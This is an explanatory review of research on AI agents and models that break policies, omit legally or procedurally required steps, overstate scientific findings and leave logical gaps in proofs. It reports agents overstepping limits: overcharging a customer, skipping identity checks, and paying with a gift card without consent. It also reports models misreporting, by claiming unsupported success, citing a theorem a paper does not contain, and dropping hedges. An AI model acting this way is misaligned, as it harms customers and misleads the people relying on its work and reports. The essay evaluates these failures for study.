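Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks. If it broke a rule in a quarter of those successes and they no longer count, its success rate falls to 60%. If it broke a rule in three quarters of them, the rate falls to 20%. A second agent that completes only 60 tasks, and breaks a rule in half of them, scores 30%. For anyone who needs the rules followed, the second agent is better than the first in the three-quarters case, even though its original score was lower.

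The actual results include a reversal of this kind. Mistral-Large-3 outscored Kimi-K2-Thinking on the shop's tasks until Cao and colleagues removed the corrupt successes.

| Model and setting | Recorded success rate | Rate without violations | Share of successes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
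| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Consistency fell more when violations counted as failures. GPT-5 completed 58% of the shop's tasks on all four attempts, but only 24% on all four without a violation.

The range of 27% to 78% covers much more than broken rules, because a wrong price or an unanswered question also counts as a violation. In Cao and colleagues' breakdown of the 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks, policy compliance errors appeared in 13 of GPT-5's 32 cases, 14 of Kimi's 36 and 23 of Mistral's 63. On those figures, the agent's actions broke the policy in about 11% of GPT-5's recorded successes, 15% of Kimi's and 28% of Mistral's. This count includes some minor breaches, such as transferring a customer to a human agent unnecessarily.

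### Objections to the count

GPT-5 graded the transcripts and was also one of the three models tested. It may have been lenient towards its own transcripts or misread the policy in the same way when grading them. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 airline cases by hand and confirmed between 93.8% and 95.2% of them, depending on the model. In a separate random sample of 150 of the judge's findings, they confirmed 89.3%.

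If one finding in ten is wrong, GPT-5's 27% falls to about 24%, so false alarms do not explain the result. The reviews covered only violations the judge had reported, so they cannot show how many it missed, and the true share could be higher.

The benchmark also had faults. In one task, a customer with a family emergency wants to cancel a basic economy ticket that the airline's policy does not allow her to cancel. GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel the ticket, change it or add insurance, and then offered her a new booking for $186. She accepted, but the model playing her ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 could not make the booking.

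The benchmark recorded a success because the database had not changed. If the agent had made the booking, which the policy allowed, the benchmark would have recorded a failure. The judge also marked the agent down for not making the booking it had promised, although the agent never had the chance. The agent had committed a real violation earlier, when it tried to transfer the customer after she had refused. Cao and colleagues say such cases are few.

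The gate also treats every violation as equally disqualifying. Another customer agreed to pay $69 for an upgrade, but Mistral's agent charged $209, which is far worse than a needless transfer. A company deciding whether to use an agent would want to know how many violations there were of each kind.

### Serious breaches and formal ones

Severity matters even more when interpreting the results of Sharma and colleagues, whose program, AgentPex, uses a model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and check transcripts against them. They applied it to 424 runs of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that adds telecom support. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke at least one procedure in 48 of its 58 runs with a perfect benchmark score.

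Many of the breaches were formal, although 83% of the perfect-scoring runs contained at least one. AgentPex recorded 723 breaches across all 140 of Claude's runs, including the unsuccessful ones. In 449 of them, the agent wrote to the customer in the same message in which it used a tool, which its instructions prohibited. This happened in 128 of the 140 runs (91%), so it could account for all 48 perfect-scoring runs with a breach, but Sharma and colleagues do not give the breakdown for those runs.

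A formal rule can still have a purpose. An agent that tells a customer "your booking is cancelled" in the same message as the cancellation request makes that claim before the cancellation has been confirmed. But in the example Sharma and colleagues describe in detail, both cancellations succeeded and the customer got what she wanted. AgentPex also marked the agent down for saying her itinerary "now makes more sense", because the instructions prohibited subjective comments.

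Another supposed breach in the same run was not looking up the bookings again after cancelling them. That step came from a plan a model had written for the task. It is a sensible step, but skipping it does not break the airline's policy.

Some of the rarer breaches were more worrying. Claude did arithmetic itself 11 times when it should have used a calculator tool, which risks a wrong charge. The sum that Sharma and colleagues quote ($248 + $259 = $507) is correct, however. By skipping identity checks, o4-mini could have let a stranger change someone's account. It never mixed text with a tool call and scored much better than Claude on following the required sequence of steps, so a company choosing between the two by that score would have picked the model that skipped identity checks.

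Sharma and colleagues checked 13 of AgentPex's reported violations by hand, all from telecom tasks, and found no false alarms. This supports the claim that agents broke their instructions, but it doesn't show how much harm the breaches would have done. The finding is best read as evidence that a perfect score is a poor guide to whether an agent followed the required procedure.

### Following the rules without finishing the job

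A more recent benchmark tests compliance and completion separately. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 systems, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 555 simulated business tasks such as transferring money and handling support requests. Of these tasks, 165 prohibit the agent from doing at least one thing, such as taking a certain action, including another customer's details in a request, or changing a record. Ordinary software checks for breaches, so the results do not depend on a model judge's opinion of what counts as one.

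The 16 systems made 2,640 attempts at those 165 tasks. In 1,764 attempts (66.8%), the agent broke no prohibition and met every other requirement. In 644 (24.4%), it broke no prohibition but failed at least one other requirement. In the remaining 232 (8.8%), it broke a prohibition.

Most failures on these tasks were therefore failures to do permitted work correctly. The 91.2% compliance rate needs careful reading, because an agent that does nothing breaks no prohibition. Banerjee and colleagues point out that an agent may avoid a forbidden action because it rejected the action, failed to act, or never had access to the necessary tool.

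The systems met all the requirements on 82.1% of attempts at the other 390 tasks. The two groups of tasks also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that prohibitions make a job harder. A fair test would run the same task with and without the prohibition.

The 8.8% is also hard to compare with Cao and colleagues' figures. They checked completed tasks for any of six kinds of violation, while Banerjee and colleagues tested newer systems, counted all attempts and checked only the prohibitions written into each task. The lower figure may reflect better models, a narrower definition of violation or both.

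In 650 runs across the full benchmark, the agent's replies passed their check but the run failed overall. One agent processed a $15.50 purchase twice, which gave the customer 310 loyalty points instead of 155. Its reply was acceptable, and anyone reading only the conversation would have had no reason to look at the account.

### When a user pushes against the rule

Users often ask for things that a rule doesn't allow, sometimes without knowing the rule exists. Developers put standing rules in a system prompt, a set of instructions that takes priority over the user's requests. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested how well 32 model configurations keep such rules when a user's request conflicts with them. On average, they followed the rules 84.6% of the time.

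Models did worse on rules about whether they could use a tool at all, obeying these 71.0% of the time on average. They obeyed a ban on one particular tool 89.5% of the time, a ban on all tools except those listed 70.4% of the time, and a ban on every tool 53.2% of the time. They obeyed limits on how to use a permitted tool, such as which account it could act on, 91.5% of the time.

These averages cover a wide range of scores. GPT 5.4 scored 100% on both kinds of tool rule, while the open model Qwen 3 235B scored 41.3% on rules about whether it could use a tool and 74.9% on rules about how to use one. The 53.2% average is therefore a poor guide to how the best models perform.

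Models also sometimes left out information that the rules required them to include. When the system prompt told them to retain specified details from a record and the user's request conflicted with that, they followed the system prompt 68.7% of the time. The same conflict can arise with required disclosures. A lender may tell its assistant to state the total cost of every loan, and a customer may ask for "just the monthly payment". An answer that gave only the monthly payment would please the customer but omit the total cost.

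Models were slightly worse at following a rule when the user's request conflicted with it but didn't mention it. Compliance averaged 85.8% when the user directly asked the model to break a rule and 83.1% when the user made an ordinary-looking request that would have the same effect, though some models showed the opposite pattern. The tests used deliberate conflicts, so they do not show how often the problem arises in normal use.

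### Prohibitions in long conversations

A model may follow a rule at the start of a conversation and break it later. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) compared prohibitions (the title's "omission constraints") with required actions as a simulated technical support conversation grew longer. Several models followed a prohibition less reliably as the conversation went on, but kept performing most required actions. A single reply could include both the incident number that the rules required and the bullet points that they prohibited.

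One possible reason is that the rules get less of the model's attention as other text accumulates. Another is that the model's earlier replies contain the required phrases, and so serve as examples to copy, but don't show which prohibitions it was following. Gamage favours the first explanation but acknowledges the experiment can't fully separate the two.

A supervisor who sees the required phrases in every reply may assume that the agent is following the other rules too. However, the evidence comes from harmless formatting rules, and most of the decline was in compliance with the rule against bullet points. The decline appeared in three of the four models with results for each rule, and the fourth hardly ever broke a rule. The models also performed some required actions unreliably. It is not known whether compliance with a rule such as "never reveal a password" declines in the same way.

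### Legal limits on written advice

In all of these tests, the prompt includes the rules. People who ask for a letter, a policy or a set of interview questions usually don't include them, and may not know which rules apply. To test a model on such requests, an evaluator has to identify the relevant law.

*HireWatch* (2026) measures violations of US employment law by 18 models and a comparison group of people who have worked in hiring. When their instructions only described the duties of a job, the people scored 1.20% on the study's measure of violations, close to the most compliant models. When the instructions included a company policy memo pressuring them, their score rose to 11.63%. Adding a strong instruction to comply with the law brought it down to 1.89%.

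Each of these conditions had only 36 to 41 people, but the results suggest that people leave out the law too. A professional who knows the rules may still set them aside when an employer's document conflicts with them. A model given the same memo faces a similar conflict between a rule in its prompt and a law that nobody has mentioned.

Financial answers can also leave out legal warnings. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025), a benchmark for financial models, scores compliance from 0 to 5. An answer that omits key legal warnings gets a 2, the same score as one that promises "guaranteed returns", though many readers would notice only the promise.

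### Access checks missing from code

Code can leave out a permission check too. A shop owner might ask a model for a web page where customers can view their invoices. A customer logs in and opens invoice 1041. The program checks that she is logged in but not that the invoice is hers, so she can change the number in the address to 1042 and read a stranger's invoice.

The program also needed to check that the invoice belongs to the person who is logged in. The owner never asked for this check, but an experienced developer would have known to include it. Nothing looks wrong when the owner tests the page, because every customer can see their own invoices.

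ICLR, a large machine learning conference, relies on anonymous review. In November 2025, a missing or faulty access check in software for the conference exposed the identities of authors, reviewers and senior reviewers for more than 10,000 papers, according to *ABSENTIA* (2026).

Standard security scanners are poorly suited to finding missing access checks. They are good at tracing dangerous data. In an SQL injection, for instance, an attacker types a database command into a form, and a scanner can follow that text from the form to the database. A missing access check involves no such text, and finding one requires information about who is supposed to see each record.

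*ABSENTIA* reports a test on 30 publicly disclosed access flaws. Two widely used scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, found none of them. A new method found 19, using language model agents that work out from the application itself what each part should guarantee and then look for ways around it. Only about half of the method's reports were correct.

The 30 flaws come from existing software rather than a sample of code written by models, so they show how easily ordinary tools miss absent checks, but not how often a model leaves them out. The risk probably depends a good deal on the request. "Show the invoice with this number" describes what the page should do, while "let customers see only their own invoices" also describes what it must prevent.

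### Restating the rule

Clearer and firmer instructions can help when a model is given a rule but doesn't apply it. McCauley and colleagues compared a plain statement of each rule with a version that also told the model to ignore attempts to override it. Average compliance on the same set of direct requests rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. Qwen 3 235B improved from 33.1% to 70.6% but still broke the rule in about three cases out of ten.

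A third version also prescribed the exact refusal to give, and average compliance was only 85.0%. Models now had to both follow the original rule and give the right refusal, so this doesn't necessarily mean that they broke the rule more often. The result suggests that developers should test each addition to a prompt, since more detailed instructions create more ways to fail.

For long conversations, Gamage recommends repeating the prohibitions at regular intervals, before compliance usually starts to fall. This remedy is plausible and easy to apply, but the study's three main conditions do not test it, because they varied the material added to the conversation rather than how often the rules appeared.

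### Checks outside the model

Developers can enforce some rules outside the model. If an agent must not use any tools, the developer can withhold them. This works every time, whereas the models in McCauley and colleagues' tests followed a written ban only about half the time. If only a manager may approve refunds above $500, the payment software can block those refunds until a manager has signed in.

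Software can also compare what a customer agreed to with what the agent is about to do. A program that stored the agreed price of the $69 upgrade would have blocked the $209 charge. For the invoice page, a developer can write a test that logs in as one customer and tries to open another's invoice.

These checks enforce only the rules built into them. The airline's booking system correctly rejected the travel certificate but then accepted the gift card because it could not check whether the customer had agreed. A consent check would have needed to cover the payment method as well as the amount.

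Rules that require judgement are harder to build into software. An airline can easily program a limit on compensation, but not a ban on misleading customers about it. Sharma and colleagues suggest using ordinary software to check precise rules and a model to judge those that depend on meaning. AgentPex takes an average of 139 seconds and costs about two cents to check a run. That makes it practical for reviewing past conversations but too slow to use before each reply, so it may find a violation only after the agent has acted, for example by sending money.

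They also recommend that developers separate mandatory rules from advice. If every impolite phrase triggers the same alert as a skipped identity check, staff will soon stop reading the alerts.

### Asking which approvals apply

Firmer prompts and outside checks don't help with a rule that nobody has thought of. Before the model drafts or acts, a user can ask it whose approval the task needs, who may see the information, and what the law or the employer requires people to disclose. The strong legal instruction in *HireWatch* is the closest evidence that such reminders work, although those figures are for people, not models.

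A model's list of approvals may be incomplete or wrong, so it is more useful as a list of questions for someone with the authority to answer them, such as the privacy officer for the hospital memo.

Questions also take time, and people asked to approve every step will soon agree without reading, so it makes sense to save questions for actions that spend money, reveal personal information or are hard to undo. In those cases the question should state exactly what the agent is about to do. In the airline example, the agent could have asked, "The certificate was rejected. May I put the $414 on your gift card instead?" Asking only "Shall I continue?" would not have warned the customer about the gift card.

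## Conclusions broader than the evidence

A summary can be up to date, use every term correctly and break no rule, yet still overstate what the research found. The hospital memo told staff that all adult patients stood to benefit from telephone calls, although everyone in the trial was 75 or older. Overgeneralisations like this usually come from leaving out details that limited a true statement, such as the age group, the dose or the length of the trial, rather than from inventing anything.

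### Three ways to widen a finding

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for three changes that models make when they summarise a study. A model may turn a result about a specific group into a generic, a statement about a whole class with no word such as "some" or "most" to show how much of the class it covers. For example, "Children like sweets" could mean some children, most or all. A model may also change the past tense to the present, so that a result from one sample sounds like a lasting fact. Or it may turn a description into a recommendation.

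One of the source texts reports a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The table gives a paraphrase of the finding, followed by versions that are each broader than the last.

| Change | Finding |
|---|---|
| None | In a 26-week trial, young people with type 2 diabetes who took 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide a week had better blood sugar control than those on a placebo. |
| Specific group to whole class | Dulaglutide improved blood sugar control in young people with type 2 diabetes. |
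| Past to present | Dulaglutide improves blood sugar control in young people with type 2 diabetes. |
| Description to recommendation | Doctors should give dulaglutide to young people with type 2 diabetes. |

The second row omits the dose, the length of the trial and the comparison with a placebo. Peters and Chin-Yee count a statement as generic only if it is in the present tense, so the first two changes usually occur together. The last row needs evidence on side effects, cost and other treatments, which a result about blood sugar doesn't provide. Llama 3.3 70B generated a claim nearly as broad, that the drug was "an effective and safe treatment option", although the conclusion that the researchers quote from the original doesn't mention safety.

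Some of the changes they counted as overgeneralisations were much smaller. One abstract said that, among adults with obesity, weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer obesity-related cancers and cancer deaths. DeepSeek changed "was" to "is" and kept the rest, including the comparison with patients who had no surgery.

### Ten models from 2025 and earlier

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 were of 200 abstracts and 600 were of 100 full medical articles. The original texts came from leading journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *The Lancet*. Two researchers recorded whether each text contained at least one of the three kinds of broad claim. A third researcher, who did not know the source of each summary, coded 100 texts and largely agreed with the first two.

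Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts in the set made a broad claim. The table shows what share of each model's summaries of those abstracts made a broad claim.

| Model | Plain request | Told to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
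| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested | not tested |

Telling models to avoid inaccuracies usually made broad claims more likely, roughly doubling the odds overall. Telling them to work step by step made no significant difference. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who try not to think of a pink elephant and so think of one. The effect may instead come from length. If the instruction produced longer summaries, each had more sentences in which a broad claim could appear, and a summary needed only one to be counted. Their analysis did not adjust for length.

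The Claude models had low rates of broad claims, and none differed significantly from the original abstracts in the main analysis. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet still made broad claims in 40% of its summaries, compared with 20% of the originals. That rate was only one percentage point below ChatGPT-4.5's, which the researchers did count as significantly higher than the originals'.

Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. The odds of a broad claim were 76% lower at a temperature of 0, the most predictable setting, than at 0.7.

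The researchers compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries of the same articles that specialists had already written for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. Summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were significantly broader than the articles, while the specialists' were not. The odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times as high in these three models' summaries as in the specialists' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

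Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* describes the models' summaries as nearly five times as likely as the specialists' to make broad claims, which is easy to misread. The figure, 4.85, is an odds ratio, and odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 40% of the specialists' summaries had made a broad claim, this ratio would put the models' share at about 76%, which is less than double. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* overgeneralised the figure by applying it to Llama as well and linking it to all 4,900 summaries. The comparison with specialists covered only 600 summaries, none of them by Llama.

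Peters and Chin-Yee offer two explanations for why models overgeneralise. Models may have learned it from scientists, who often do the same in their papers, or from raters who preferred confident, widely applicable answers during training. The second explanation fits the earlier finding that people miss more errors in assertive answers, but the study tested neither.

### Newer models and longer reports

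All ten models date from March 2025 or earlier, so these rates describe older models. No published study appears to have repeated the test on models from 2026. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, tried the same three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that they did not reliably broaden the conclusions. Grawitch calls this result anecdotal because the models were tested on only one text, Peters and Chin-Yee's own paper.

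*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) is the closest test of this problem in 2026 models. The researchers took reports that cite many documents and checked whether each main conclusion was stronger or broader than the cited documents supported. One agent collected passages that supported the conclusion, and another looked for passages that limited or contradicted it. A model judge then scored the conclusion from 1, for a fair account of the evidence, to 5. The researchers treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading.

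On the largest set of questions, the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, about 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. One report stated that models using self-attention, a common design, need far fewer parameters and are less prone to overfitting (learning the quirks of their training data). The cited documents supported these advantages only in particular comparisons and showed that some of these models can overfit more when data is scarce.

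The exact rates are uncertain, because a human annotator gave 3 or more to only 62% of the sampled conclusions that the judge had scored 3 or more. But even a rate well below the judge's would mean that many conclusions are broader than the evidence supports.

Claude models broadened conclusions least in the 2025 study, and Utrecht University relayed the researchers' advice to prefer them, but here they did worse than OpenAI's models. The tasks were too different to show that Claude had declined. A buyer should still be wary of relying on an older version's good results with abstracts when choosing a model for research reports.

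Human writers still have an advantage in ordinary summaries. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On five-point scales, readers rated the human summaries between 0.17 and 0.51 points higher for faithfulness and informativeness, but rated those by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 slightly higher for coherence. Faithfulness covers every departure from the source, so overgeneralisation may explain only part of the gap.

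### How people and models read a generic

A generic misleads when readers take it more broadly than the writer meant it. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested how 192 laypeople, 240 people with postgraduate or professional degrees, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 interpret generics. The study used 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine, each in three versions: a generic (such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), a past-tense version, and one with "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was on five-point scales.

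Psychologists rated the generics 0.32 points less widely applicable than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points less. ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points more widely applicable than laypeople did and more than a point more credible. DeepSeek rated them 0.53 points more widely applicable. A medical researcher who writes a generic may therefore expect readers to assume limits that the public and chatbots will not.

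The specialists' ratings are not necessarily correct. DeepSeek often justified a high rating by citing established research, and a model may be able to draw on more of the literature than a psychologist answering a survey. Peters and colleagues accept this, but reply that even a well-supported generic claim can hide differences between individuals, and that published research underrepresents studies that found no effect.

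People, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek were also asked which wording would best report a statistically significant result of medium size. Of the people who chose a wording, 64% preferred "this study suggests" and 6% preferred a generic statement with no qualifier. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic statement in 26 of 50 responses, and argued in one that hedging can "dilute the message". DeepSeek chose it in two.

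Peters and colleagues suggest that models may overuse generics in summaries because they rate generics too highly. DeepSeek's answers count against a simple version of this idea, since it rated generics much more credible than laypeople did but rarely chose to write one. The study didn't ask either model to write summaries, so the link between ratings and summaries remains a guess.

### When a broader claim is fair

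Some generics are well supported. Many large trials have found that statins prevent heart attacks, so a model may be right to state this in general terms even if the abstract in its prompt describes a single trial. Peters and Chin-Yee agree that broad claims can be warranted, and they did not judge whether those in their sample were warranted. They argue that someone who asks for a summary of a text wants to know what that text concluded. Their argument is persuasive because the reader of a summary can't tell whether a broad claim rests on twenty other trials or on none. The argument matters less for someone who only wants to know whether statins work.

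Grawitch objects that people read summaries to find out what research means, and that abstracts are deliberately cautious, so ordinary interpretation will look like a mistake when compared with an abstract. The best answer to this comes from *NEJM Journal Watch*, whose specialists also had to shorten and explain but wrote summaries that were not significantly broader than the articles. However, those specialists write for other doctors, and Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that a university press office might exaggerate more.

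A summary can be short without widening the claim. "In a 26-week trial, dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes" takes 19 words. It leaves out the dose, but readers can see that there was a trial and roughly what to look for. *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* (Spitale and Germani, 2026) argues that whether readers can recover the missing context matters more than how much a summary removes. By that standard, "dulaglutide improves blood sugar control" is worse than its length would suggest, because readers can't tell that anything is missing.

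A harder problem for the 2025 study is that it measured departure from the source, not from the truth. Scientists overstate their own results too, according to *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for comparing the claims in machine learning papers with the evidence in them. In Peters and Chin-Yee's sample, 88 of the 100 abstracts from general science journals already made a broad claim. A model would pass the test if it copied an unjustified claim from one of these abstracts, but would fail if it broadened a cautious claim, even if later trials supported the broader version.

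Peters told Live Science that generalisation "can seem benign, or even helpful" until the reader notices that the meaning has changed. That describes the dulaglutide summary well, but it hardly fits the change from "was associated" to "is associated". The study counted both, so it strongly supports the claim that the older models dropped limits but gives little indication of how often they misled anyone.

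### When "may" becomes "does"

Hedges, such as "may" or "suggests", make a claim less certain. Removing one makes the claim sound more certain, even if it still covers the same people. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a chest X-ray report. The report mentioned chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, as one possible reason for extra space behind the breastbone. Qwen3 8B, a small model, reworded the sentence to say that the disease was the reason.

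Models rewrote scientific findings as newspaper reports and paraphrased sentences from X-ray reports. GPT-5.4-mini then compared each rewritten sentence with its original and judged which sounded more certain. The table shows how often the rewritten version sounded more certain or less certain than the original for three of the larger models.

| Model | News: more certain | News: less certain | X-rays: more certain | X-rays: less certain |
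|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

Models raised certainty more often than they lowered it in most of these tests, but GPT-5.4 did the opposite in its news reports. Newspaper style explains some of the changes, since journalists also changed how certain a finding sounded in 23.9% of the human-written news versions of the same findings, about half as often as GPT-5.4. Small differences between models may not mean much, because people often disagreed about which of two sentences sounded more certain. The judge matched the average human view better than a typical individual did, though.

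Repeated rewriting can make the problem worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the X-ray sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. If a hospital used a model to draft a note, shorten it and turn it into a letter, the text could lose hedges at each stage, even if no single change looked serious.

*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), a study of Japanese YouTube videos, found that summaries mainly lost conversational expressions of doubt and kept more of the formal ones. A summary can therefore sound suitably cautious even when it leaves out the speaker's own hesitation, and counting words like "may" will miss some of that loss.

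Hedges are also becoming rarer in some of the texts that models summarise. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging words in machine learning abstracts fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words after language models came into use. Models may be removing hedges when scientists use them to write, but the field's style may also have changed for other reasons.

### Keeping the limits in

Research agents often leave out caveats because they never read them. Singha Roy and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked mostly from short search extracts, which may not include caveats further down the page.

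The researchers then gave both models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence. The share of conclusions that scored 3 or more fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either change alone had a much smaller effect, because a model can't report limits it hasn't read and may ignore them even after reading them. Sonnet 5's share was 44% with only the instruction and 51% with only the documents.

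Instructions were less effective at preserving hedges. Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty. With these instructions, the share of news rewrites that changed the certainty fell from 64% to 42%. The remaining changes no longer clearly tended to increase certainty, but someone relying on a single sentence may still get the wrong level of certainty.

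Lowering the temperature does not reliably prevent overbroad conclusions either. It reduced broad claims in the 2025 study, but in Belem and colleagues' tests a temperature of 0 changed the certainty of more sentences, mostly by increasing it. The two studies used different models and measured different things, so developers would need to test the setting on their own task.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers could automatically tell models to report results in the past tense, though they did not test this. The later survey is a reason to expect only modest gains. In it, past-tense conclusions seemed less widely applicable and slightly more credible than generics, but laypeople still read them much more broadly than psychologists and biomedical researchers did.

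Stating a finding's limits is safer than hoping readers will infer them from a verb. A user can ask the model to include the people studied, the length of the study and the comparison in the same sentence as the result. Anyone checking the summary can then compare those details with the source.

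## Gaps in the reasoning

A conclusion can fail to follow from its evidence even when it is no broader than that evidence. The last claim in the hospital memo was only about the memo's own pilot, but it attributed a fall in readmissions to the telephone calls when the fall could have had another cause.

A logical gap is a step whose conclusion does not follow from what the text has stated, even if every sentence before it is true. The conclusion may also be true, but the text hasn't given readers enough reason to believe it.

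### Five forms of gap

The examples in the table come from an invented report about a school.

| Form | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | The new boiler burns less gas than the old one. Therefore it will save the school money. | The boiler may cost more than it saves in gas. |
| Association taken for cause | Pupils who attend the breakfast club get better marks. Therefore the club improves marks. | Pupils who arrive early may be more diligent anyway. |
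| Circular step | The survey is accurate, because its results match what parents think. We know what parents think from the survey. | The survey is the only evidence of its own accuracy. |
| Skipped case | Pupils who live nearby can walk, and those on a bus route can take the bus. Therefore every pupil can get to school without a car. | Some pupils may live far away and off the bus routes. |
| Distant contradiction | Page 3: "The hall seats 200." Page 19: "All 260 pupils will sit the exam in the hall together." | The plan on page 19 needs 60 more seats than the hall has. |

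Contradictions are a special case, because at least one of the two passages must be wrong. Each passage looks fine on its own, and a reader on page 19 may have forgotten what page 3 said.

Writers leave out premises all the time, usually with good reason. "It's Sunday, so the school is closed" is a fair inference for anyone who knows that schools close on Sundays. An unstated premise becomes a gap when it is doubtful, or when readers can't be expected to know it.

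A writer uses "therefore" or "so" to signal that one statement follows from another, but the word adds no evidence. Training text is full of conclusions that begin with these words, so a model can easily write one that sounds right whether or not the earlier sentences support it. Replacing the word with "and" often exposes the gap. "The new boiler burns less gas, and it will save the school money" plainly makes two claims, and the second needs its own support.

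Experts can find a gap harder to see because they may supply the missing step without noticing. GPT-5.2 similarly supplied what was missing from the shortened definition of standby redundancy.

### A gap in a sixty-page proof

Mathematics is the clearest test of reasoning because a proof must hold in every case and experts can usually agree on whether it does. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes a gap in Fukui's own attempt to prove a well-known conjecture about magic squares, which are grids where every row, column and diagonal has the same sum. The conjecture is that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers.

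At one point the sixty-page proof needed to show that the values of certain expressions are never square numbers. It showed only the weaker claim that the expressions are not squares of polynomials. For example, *t*² + 1 is not the square of any polynomial, but when *t* = 0 its value is 1, which is a square number. If *t* can be a fraction, there are more exceptions, such as *t* = 3/4, which gives 25/16, the square of 5/4.

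"This expression is not a square, therefore its values are not squares" reads well because it uses "square" in two slightly different senses. But the inference is invalid. For example, *t*² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, but its value at *t* = 0 is 1, which is a square number. The conclusion might still hold for the expressions in Fukui's proof, but nothing in the proof supports it.

### How mathematicians grade prose proofs

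Early tests of models in mathematics mostly used competitions such as the AIME, in which every answer is a whole number. A model can get the number right with a faulty argument. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) evaluated the full proofs that 11 leading models wrote for the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and concluded that the models had substantial limitations in producing rigorous proofs.

Models have improved greatly since then, and mathematicians now test them on research problems. *First Proof* (2026) introduced a project that uses questions whose answers mathematicians have found in their own work but not yet published, so a model cannot look them up. The first ten questions, released in February, had no formal grading scheme. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt as estimating that models had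 together solved "maybe eight" of them, while also producing thousands of pages of garbage. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review.

In *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), by Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 30 specialists graded 39 proofs by four AI systems without knowing which system had written which proof. At least two specialists read each proof. The editors passed 17 proofs, judging 5 essentially flawless and 12 in need of minor revisions. Of the rest, they judged 3 in need of major revisions and rejected 19.

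Referees asked for minor revisions if they were so confident that a mathematician in the field could fix a gap that they would not need to see the correction. If they would need to check it, they asked for major revisions. This rule also works for other kinds of writing, because it distinguishes steps the writer skipped to save space from steps that may not exist. Referees could not grade a correct proof lower than minor revisions, however badly written it was.

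Not every failure was a gap. Two of the rejected proofs tried to prove the opposite of the right answer, and several admitted that they were incomplete. But the referees also found most of the forms in the table:

- One proof by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was circular. It relied on a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially the statement it had been asked to prove, and attributed this to a paper that does not contain it.
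- A proof by Momus, a system from Princeton, split the problem into cases, solved an easy one and then declared success on the basis of an unjustified claim.
- Another proof by Momus began by saying that it was only a partial solution, but much of the rest read as if the solution were complete.
- On another problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only "almost everywhere", a technical phrase that allows some exceptions. The proof itself called this the "key point", and the referees thought a non-expert would struggle to find the error.

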